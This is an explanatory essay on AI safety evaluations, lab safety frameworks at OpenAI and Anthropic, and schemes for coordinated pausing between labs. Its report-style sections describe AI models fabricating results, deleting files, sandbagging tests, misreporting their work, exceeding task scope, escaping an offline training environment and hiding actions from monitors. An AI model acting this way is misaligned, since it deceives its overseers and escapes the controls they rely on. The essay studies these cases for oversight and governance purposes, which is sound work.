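# Using safety evaluations to coordinate AI labs, and why shared evaluations are harder to keep honest than internal ones

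## What safety evaluations are and why labs would share them

A safety evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of the capabilities and tendencies that bear on whether an AI model is dangerous. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. They test their own models and also bring in outside organisations, called third-party evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual method, in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses.

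Most evaluations help a lab decide what to do with its own model. Since about 2023, researchers and later the labs have discussed a more ambitious use, in which several labs agree to slow down, pause or add safeguards when tests show that a model has become dangerous. Each lab would then have to believe its competitors' own test results.

### Capability and tendency

A capability test measures whether a model can do something when testers try hard to make it succeed, while a tendency test measures what the model does when it isn't told which way to act.

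*Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) describes a test of whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Beth Barnes then led the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), now one of the best-known third-party evaluators. One small step in the test was to edit the program that ran the model so that it would report how much more text the model could take in. An OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-003, sensibly handed part of the job to a second copy of itself, which searched the program file for the relevant passage. The copy found nothing, but it reported matches and made up a summary of them. The model also confused the server, the program and its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and quite often deleted all the files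 on the server. Barnes judged that further training would not fix these failures.

A tendency test can measure sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. A tester can ask a question with a known answer, include a wrong opinion from the user, and count how often the model agrees with it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured sycophancy along with bias, truthfulness and excessive refusal.

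The two sorts of test support different arguments for safety. In 2023, Barnes said, the only reason to feel safe about a model was that it could not do the dangerous thing, since her team's models did not refuse to try. She expected later arguments to rest on a model's good behaviour, and testers would then have to ask whether they had checked all the circumstances. That question is much harder to answer, because a model that behaves well in a thousand scenarios may behave badly in the next one, or may behave well because it recognises the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, has warned that labs are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

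A safety evaluation also differs from an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a set of questions with a score. As Barnes explained to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, evaluators start from a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen. They work out what the AI would have to do in that story and turn those activities into tasks they can run and repeat. Something gets lost at each step. For example, testers can't let a model commit real crimes to measure its ability, so they build an imitation and then have to argue that the results carry over to the real world.

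### What a test result depends on

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Without it, a capable model can look harmless. Barnes told Filan that models fall short of their abilities almost by default, for example by giving up on tasks or asking a nonexistent user for help, and that a prompt in the wrong format can make a model seem much less capable than it is. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accounts for this. The company aims to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available tools, and still treats any one attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the world.

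A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. A lab that tests a model is testing a particular checkpoint, and an earlier or later one may have different abilities. Barnes proposed testing checkpoints at close intervals, so that if a model suddenly lost an ability, someone could go back to that stretch of training and find out why.

The harness, or scaffolding, is the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Barnes's replication test, the harness offered three commands that let the model run code on the server, start a new copy of itself with its own task, and think out loud. The choice of harness can change a result in either direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that scaffolding made some models more resistant to sycophancy and others less so, with no pattern a tester could use to predict which. The study did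 not test more serious risks, such as help with weapons or deliberate deception, partly because such tests could reveal new methods of attack, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to them.

A threshold is a test result at which a lab has said it will do something, such as pause or add safeguards. Labs set thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do about the results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. "High" covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at that level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. "Critical" covers capabilities that could create new routes to severe harm, and a model at that level also needs safeguards during development.

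### Internal and shared use

An internal evaluation is one a lab runs on its own model to inform its own decisions. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the routine to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests that leads up to a release decision. If a model is very good at hacking, for example, the lab may train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public. If the model lies or strays from its assignment, the lab may disclose this or postpone the release.

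A shared evaluation is one whose result other labs, governments or the public are meant to rely on, regardless of who ran it. An evaluation that a lab hires outsiders to run purely for its own information is still internal. A private test by the lab's own staff becomes shared once the lab cites it to show others that it has kept a promise.

Labs have a commercial reason to want shared evaluations. In a statement of 30 November 2026, signed by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, it said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify. OpenAI argued that shared standards would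 let progress continue without putting more cautious labs at a disadvantage. It suggested basing these standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. The episode shows that a lab will sometimes slow down alone, and investors did not obviously mind, since Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day. But a six-week delay is a small test of a lab's willingness to slow down, and one day's share price is poor evidence of what a longer delay would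 cost.

A little algebra shows where trust comes in. Write *b* for what a lab gains, in safety above all, when every lab slows down together; *c* for what it loses by slowing down alone; and *t* for what it gains by carrying on while the others slow down. Measure each against the case in which nobody slows down. A lab that puts probability *p* on its rivals slowing down does better to slow down itself only if

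*p*(*b* − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *c* is three times as large as *b* − *t*, the lab needs to be more than 75% sure that its rivals will hold back. If *t* is as large as *b*, no degree of confidence is enough, because carrying on is at least as good for the lab whatever its rivals do. An evaluation that every lab trusted would raise *p*. Unless a lab could fool the evaluation, it would also reduce *t*, because rivals would notice that the lab had carried on past a threshold and would stop holding back.

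Some people in the industry doubt that this is the labs' real motive. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, has argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Both motives could be at work, and either way outsiders have a reason to look closely at the tests.

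### Where the idea came from

Barnes's talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2023 was an early and unusually explicit argument for shared evaluations. She began by asking why anyone would build an AI system that threatened humanity. Probably they would either wrongly think it was safe, or know it was risky but feel that somebody else was about to do something dangerous anyway. A good test directly addresses the mistaken belief that a system is safe. It also eases the pressure to act before others do, if it is specific enough for labs to agree in advance on what they will do when a model reaches a given result. Her draft slides summarize the plan as "Do evals, see danger" and "Make standards".

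Barnes thought labs would sign a commitment that takes effect only when a model proves dangerous. A lab that expects no danger soon gives up little by signing, and people who disagree about how soon danger will come can still agree on what to do when it does. She thought the obstacles were "the lack of good measurement and difficulty trusting auditors", and she acknowledged that her own tests were far from solving this. People had to stand in for the outside world when a task involved spending money or deceiving someone. They also had to judge whether the model had succeeded at some tasks, and they sometimes helped it past an obstacle to see how far it was from succeeding alone. This left the auditor some "wiggle room", which she hoped to narrow with detailed written procedures but did not expect to remove.

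The plan was meant to hold labs to account through an outside test. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes described a process in which "someone checks whether they're safe" before anyone builds dangerous systems, and certainly before they reach the public. In the talk she imagined that a few friendly labs would adopt a standard first and governments would then make it mandatory. She thought the effort might gain about a year once models had become very capable.

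Part of this has happened, though it falls some way short of the mandatory standard Barnes had in mind. In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading labs promised the White House internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. In September 2026 six companies signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a safety framework together for several weeks, but he gave no details, according to InfoCom. OpenAI also called for common international standards because differences between evaluations make it harder for countries to compare risks. It added that such standards would not automatically bring licensing or mandatory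 review before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

### Why a shared result is harder to trust

Barnes attributed the difficulty to the auditor's possible bias for or against a lab. The lab's own incentives are at least as much of a problem. A lab that fools itself about a model suffers some of the consequences, because the model may damage its systems, harm its customers or force an expensive withdrawal. But it gains by fooling its rivals, because they hold back while it carries on. The rivals also lack the context to notice. Context here means what insiders know about a result and outsiders usually do not, such as the training data, failed runs, test settings, raw transcripts and staff doubts. These differences may make shared evaluations harder to keep honest than internal ones, a claim that still needs to be tested.

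Shared evaluations may not always be harder to keep honest than internal ones. A lab that deceives itself about a dangerous model would suffer only part of the harm, since much of it would fall on other people, and a team with a release date to meet may be willing to mislead its own management. Outsiders can also sometimes evaluate a model well with very limited access. Barnes's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 without being able to fine-tune it (train it further), and concluded that it was far from able to replicate on its own. She told Filan that the team had forecast how often the public would later find abilities it had missed, and that the result was at the low end of the forecast. But the team's conclusion depended on the assumption that OpenAI had made a reasonable effort to train the model sensibly and had left no easy improvement undone. Barnes's team had to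 take this on trust, though OpenAI's staff knew whether it was true, and no agreement between labs depended on the answer at the time.

A shared evaluation involves three parties, which have access to very different amounts of information. The lab can examine everything, from training data to abandoned tests, although even its own researchers cannot read a model's reasoning directly from its weights.

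The lab decides what an outside evaluator can see and for how long. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but gave it four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard which states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Labs can also give much more access, as Anthropic did recently when it let METR review internal data and interview staff.

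Rival labs, governments and the public rely on the result but usually see the least. They get a system card, the report that a lab publishes with a new model, which can include little detail on how the lab got its numbers. Data that a lab volunteers may not help them much either. When OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time, the values came from the company's internal code and outsiders could not verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

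## How a lab acts on its own evaluation results

A lab that finds something alarming in its own model needs a procedure for deciding what to do next. Anthropic published the first such procedure in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks share, including a timetable for tests, efforts to draw out the model's full capabilities during testing, conditions for halting development, and some internal and external oversight. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks, but labs still do most of the testing and judging themselves.

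### The route from test to decision at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

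OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) that only its own staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Staff first run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. Staff then record the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them.

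The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", in which experts might try to misuse the model or an outside organisation might run a laboratory study. A score above the indicative threshold doesn't determine the decision, because the group also weighs other evidence, such as doubts about the test's method. This discretion can make the decision more or less cautious. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European law, that it had treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were.

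For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could still occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot hold up a decision.

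The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, and can report a suspected breach of the policy. These rights matter a good deal for honesty inside the company, because a manager who misreported a result would know that colleagues could ask to see it.

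The public gets less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context, but it may redact or summarise all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users about its coding work. The promise applies to released models, so OpenAI may publish no report on a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company.

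OpenAI has added steps since version 2. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it moves from there to the public. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, a looser arrangement than the one for releases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that a lab should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

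One of the strictest clauses in version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still preparing the new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, meaning the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

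OpenAI announced stronger safeguards at the same time. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that the company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, after pausing much of its model development for two weeks. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

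A rival would have to guess whether OpenAI kept to its clause. Version 2 spells out safeguards only for the High level, so outsiders can't use it to check the Critical ones. It is also unclear whether "further development" means work on the dangerous model alone or on its successors too, though someone at OpenAI presumably knows how the company read the clause in August.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

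Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on periodic reports. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions, according to extracts from its announcement on the website AI for Less Suffering. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with concrete plans for security, alignment (making models act as people intend), safeguards and policy. The policy provides for external review of the Risk Reports and sets rules for how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get.

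According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the company's board, gained a role in this process in April 2026. It can now request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Someone who objects to a decision can therefore raise it with the Trust as well as with the management that made it. The Trust cannot use these powers to stop a release, though ignoring a critical review would be awkward for Anthropic.

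At OpenAI, most of the formal checks come just before a release, and the people who advise on the release are appointed by the people who decide on it. The Trust must approve Anthropic's reviewers, which makes them somewhat more independent, but they review a report that Anthropic wrote. Reviewers can spot a weak argument in such a report fairly easily, but it is harder for them to notice that the report omits a failed evaluation run.

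### What insiders can do about an odd result

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Sequitur Research, an outside tester, had found large improvements, while SecureBio's results were mixed. He suspected that the model had recognised the tests and held back, and he wished for "more curiosity around the places where scores regressed". A member of the lab's staff can find out quite a lot about such a drop in an afternoon, whereas an outsider with the published scores can do little more than suspect a cause.

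The simplest step is to run the test again. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about once in 20 tries. After 300 straight failures, the limit falls to about 1%. As a rough rule, the limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. Lab staff can see how many attempts a score is based on and request more, which takes only computing time.

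Reading the transcripts shows how the model got its score. In Barnes's replication test, a tester who looked only at the final answer could have mistaken the second copy's invented search results for success. When a model fails, the transcript can show that it gave up, refused, lost its connection to a tool, or wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test.

Staff can also look at the training data. The lab may have filtered out dangerous biology, which would explain a lower score without any concealment by the model. The data may also contain the test questions, which would make a high score meaningless. Staff can then try stronger elicitation, with better tools or further training. For a model that may be underperforming deliberately, OpenAI's framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can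 do.

The easiest way for a lab to check a result is to ask the person who ran the test. That person may remember that a server crashed halfway through, or that someone changed a setting on the last evening. System cards rarely include such details, and an outside reader wouldn't know to ask about them.

Insiders can still be wrong about their own records. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One was an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The GPT-6.2 card, in passages that thezvi quotes, describes a related concern that a model helping with research could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments, in ways that look like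 ordinary work. As a lab hands more of its testing to models, its staff can rely less on firsthand knowledge of how the tests were run.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests.

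Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model did not always accurately report its actions. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission, and it reportedly tried to use external tools in unsafe ways. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

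Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to what Jain called laziness, a tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. This improvement may be connected to the failures. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful to customers, but some obstacles are there to stop it, and OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits.

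None of these reports names the person who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework it would have been the chief executive or his designate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, but it isn't certain that the framework was the reason for the decision. The framework covers deception only indirectly, since it isn't one of the three areas. A model with High or Critical capabilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and one argument that OpenAI accepts for such safeguards is that the model reliably follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 was about as good at hacking as GPT-6, a habit of exceeding its instructions would have undermined that argument. But Jain may simply have been describing a standard for products. The difference matters to anyone hoping to rely on the framework, because OpenAI would be obliged to do the same next time only if the framework was the reason.

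Outsiders could confirm very little. They had OpenAI's statements, but not the scores, the names of the tests or the size of the decline. The statements were consistent; seven weeks later, OpenAI again gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. That finding makes problems with GPT-6 Astra's successor more plausible, but it was about a different model.

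A company that wanted to drop a release for commercial reasons could have given the same explanation. I doubt this is what happened, since few companies would choose to call their own product deceptive the day before their annual developer conference.

GPT-6.2 Astra makes the standard harder to work out. According to its system card, as thezvi quotes it, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Jain had complained about GPT-6.1's reporting too. Perhaps the problem was much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI monitored the model more closely. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so a reader cannot tell how much better GPT-6.2 was than the version OpenAI held back.

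### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, about a week before the GPT-6.1 news, an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The model, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got out through a weakness in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

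During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which is probably more credible than a broader claim would have been.

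An incident caught by monitoring, not a test score, led to this pause. OpenAI decided that the incident was serious enough to stop work, and later that its repairs were good enough to resume. This may be sensible for an internal decision, because OpenAI's engineers knew the systems and the company would suffer if another model escaped. But it has obvious problems as a signal to competitors. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate weaknesses they had found. OpenAI also announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times. A rival that had slowed down in response and was waiting for that announcement would have held back three weeks longer than OpenAI.

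### Whether the lab wants the truth

The September episode supports the view that internal results are honest because the lab needs them to be. Its staff want to know if a model can escape. But their priorities differ by job. Safety staff may lose standing if they miss a danger, product teams have customers waiting, and executives have to weigh both concerns against revenue and rivals' progress. People can therefore soften an accurate result considerably before it reaches the person who decides.

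Some staff hold more than one of these interests. Business Standard quotes Jain as saying that much of the work on Astra had gone into training it to understand the limits of a task. If the people who train a model to behave well also judge whether it behaves well enough, they know where to look for failures but also have a reason to hope they won't find any.

The team that runs a lab's evaluations can also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. An employee could check by seeing who now does the work, but outsiders have only conflicting accounts of whether the team still exists.

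Deadlines are a plausible cause of poor testing, though there is less public evidence for this than one might expect. The best example, SecureBio's shortened time with Astra, concerns an outside tester. OpenAI has also said that its tests must keep pace with frequent releases, so it relies on automated evaluations and uses deep dives more sparingly. This is reasonable, but it means the release schedule helps determine how closely anyone examines a model. The GPT-6.1 decision is evidence to the contrary, because test results took priority over a planned launch.

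A lab can also change the rule that a result would trigger. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and management decides whether to adopt them. Version 2 removed persuasion from the areas it covers and lowered the priority of safety drills. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

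### Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a rewritten rule. Its original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

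Anthropic said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the benefits and shortcomings of the old one, and would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument for tying a pause to competitors is the inequality from the previous section, together with the point that one lab's pause may not make the world any safer if the rivals who carry on are less careful. GovAI gave the change qualified support, arguing that it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the policy and how other companies reacted.

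Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The case against the change is that a pledge to pause matters most when a lab has the most to lose by pausing, and the new condition removes the pledge in those circumstances. If American labs are as close together as Amodei has suggested, a pledge that depends on a significant lead might seldom apply. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead from what it can learn about competitors' unreleased models. A company that has replaced one promise because it became inconvenient may also do so with later promises.

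I think the case against the change is stronger as an argument about coordination than about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic delayed training in November without any announced agreement among the labs, so it can evidently still slow down by choice. But rivals and governments need to know beforehand what a lab will do about a bad result, and they could learn more about that from the old pledge than they can from the new policy. GovAI's point still has some force, because a firm promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure would have misled everyone who relied on it.

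### Five checks on a result

People can rely on an evaluation only if the lab tested the right model, brought out its full ability, used questions the model hadn't already seen, reported all the relevant results and then did what it had said it would do. Inside a lab, somebody has the access to check each of these conditions.

| Check | What it involves | Who inside a lab can perform it |
|---|---|---|
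| Right model | Compare the checkpoint and settings in the test with the version that people will use | Engineers who manage training and release |
| Full elicitation | Retry with better prompts, tools or further training, and with refusals removed | The evaluation team, with help from the researchers who trained the model |
| Clean test set | Search the training data for the test questions and answers | Staff with access to the training data |
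| Complete reporting | Compare the report with the log of every run, including failures | Evaluation staff, and internal reviewers who ask for the logs |
| Action taken | Compare the framework and the reviewers' advice with what the lab did | Board members, internal reviewers, and employees who can see the advice |

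## Deciding what a shared result obliges each lab to do

A safety framework binds only the lab that wrote it. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, its framework set conditions for OpenAI but could not stop Anthropic or Google DeepMind from training a model with the same abilities. Labs that want to rely on one another's tests have to agree beforehand on what a bad result would require each of them to do.

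The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) quotes this passage and calls a 2023 scheme the most developed proposal for a pause.

### How coordinated pausing would work

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out that scheme in five steps:

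1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

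During the pause, a lab would stop training runs in progress, including fine-tuning, and postpone planned ones. It would hold back the release of the failed model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. A lab can't restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download, so members of the scheme would have to keep their frontier models closed. The lab whose model failed would also isolate it and guard it against theft.

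Alaga and Schuett wanted the test that ends a pause to be harder than the one that starts it, so a model that had failed might have to pass a more demanding and more varied set of evaluations. They expected whoever decided whether to end the pause to need some discretion, because no score could show whether the lab understood the problem.

Alaga and Schuett left two definitions open: how dangerous a model must be to fail, and which other models count as similar. Both gaps would cause trouble in practice. If the labs had agreed to treat OpenAI's Critical rating as a failed test, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to decide whether their own best models were similar to Astra. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data and computing power, but labs keep much of this secret. A lab that wanted to carry on could claim that its model was different, and its rivals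 would have little evidence to dispute this.

### Four ways to get labs to pause

The scheme has four versions. In all of them, a failed set of evaluations is the trigger, and meeting a safety threshold is the condition for resuming. They differ in who runs the tests and who has power over the labs.

| Version | Who runs the tests | How other labs hear of a failure | Who decides when work resumes | What a lab risks by carrying on |
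|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The labs or outsiders | From published results | Each lab for itself | Bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | From the lab whose model failed | The labs together | Penalties under the contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | From the auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | From a regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Fines |

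Public pressure is the easiest version to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett liked it least. Labs would publish their results before a release, giving outside researchers time to raise concerns. But a lab could choose tests that its model was likely to pass, and public attention might fade if pauses were rare.

A pausing agreement would turn the promise to pause into a contract, with an independent arbitrator for disputes. Alaga and Schuett doubted that labs would sign one, and pointed out that a lab could pay the penalty and carry on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could instead require its members to promise to pause. Each lab would then make a commitment to the Forum rather than sign a contract with its competitors.

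They thought a mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable. Every lab would face the same tests and thresholds, and a lab that paused could not resume without the auditor's permission. However, a pause could cost a lab billions of dollars, and labs might hesitate to give one organisation that much power, especially if its decisions involved subjective judgment.

A legal duty would probably produce the highest compliance, and it is the only option that gives elected governments a say in the decision. It would also take the longest to set up. Labs might lobby for weak rules, and a regulator might feel pressure to go easy on the industry.

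A lab could also report a danger that doesn't exist. A leading lab could do this to hold back its rivals, and a lab that had fallen behind could do it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett proposed open testing and protection for whistleblowers as remedies, since faking a failure would probably require several teams to cooperate. This problem hardly arises with internal evaluations, because a lab gains nothing by reporting a false danger to its own staff.

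Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They worried that labs might spend a pause improving their algorithms and then make a sudden leap in capability when it ended. Spending the pause on safety research might not prevent this, since some safety techniques also make models more capable. A pause that looked unnecessary afterwards could make people less willing to believe the next warning. They thought Chinese companies were unlikely to catch up during a pause, partly because of American limits on chip exports, but they were judging conditions in 2023.

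### An example with two labs

An invented example puts numbers on the inequality from the first section. Labs A and B have models of about equal ability, and each has promised to pause if its own model fails a test. Lab A's model has just failed. The table shows how much each lab values each outcome.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4 for each | 0 for A, 3 for B |
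| **Lab A continues** | 3 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

Both labs would rather pause together than continue together. Let *p* be the probability Lab A assigns to Lab B really pausing. Pausing is worth 4*p* to Lab A on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

Suppose Lab A is 90% sure that Lab B would report a failed test honestly, and 70% sure that it would pause after reporting one. Multiplying the two gives a 63% chance that Lab B would do both, which is below two thirds, so Lab A continues. If Lab A trusted the test completely, the figure would rise to 70% and Lab A would pause. An honest test can change Lab A's decision here only because Lab A already has a fair amount of faith in Lab B's promise to pause. If Lab A were only 60% sure that Lab B would keep that promise, even a perfect test would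 leave the figure below two thirds.

Adding labs makes this harder. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are roughly five frontier labs, so each would have to trust four others. If a pause works only when everyone joins, and each of the four has an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is about 66%, which is slightly too low for a pause to be worthwhile at the values in the table.

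A test also affects how much the labs value a pause. If Lab A doubted that the models were dangerous, it might value a joint pause at only 2, no more than carrying on together. Lab A would then never gain by pausing, whatever Lab B did. If both labs trusted the test, its result could correct that view. Barnes's argument holds up best here, since she expected good tests to remove the mistaken belief that a system is safe.

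Suppose instead that continuing while the other lab pauses is worth 5 rather than 3, perhaps because that lab would win most of the market. Continuing is now worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing, whatever *p* is. Even if Lab A were certain that Lab B would pause, it would get 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. Lab B is in the same position, so both continue and get 2 each. Honest tests alone can't solve this problem, because neither lab is mistaken about anything.

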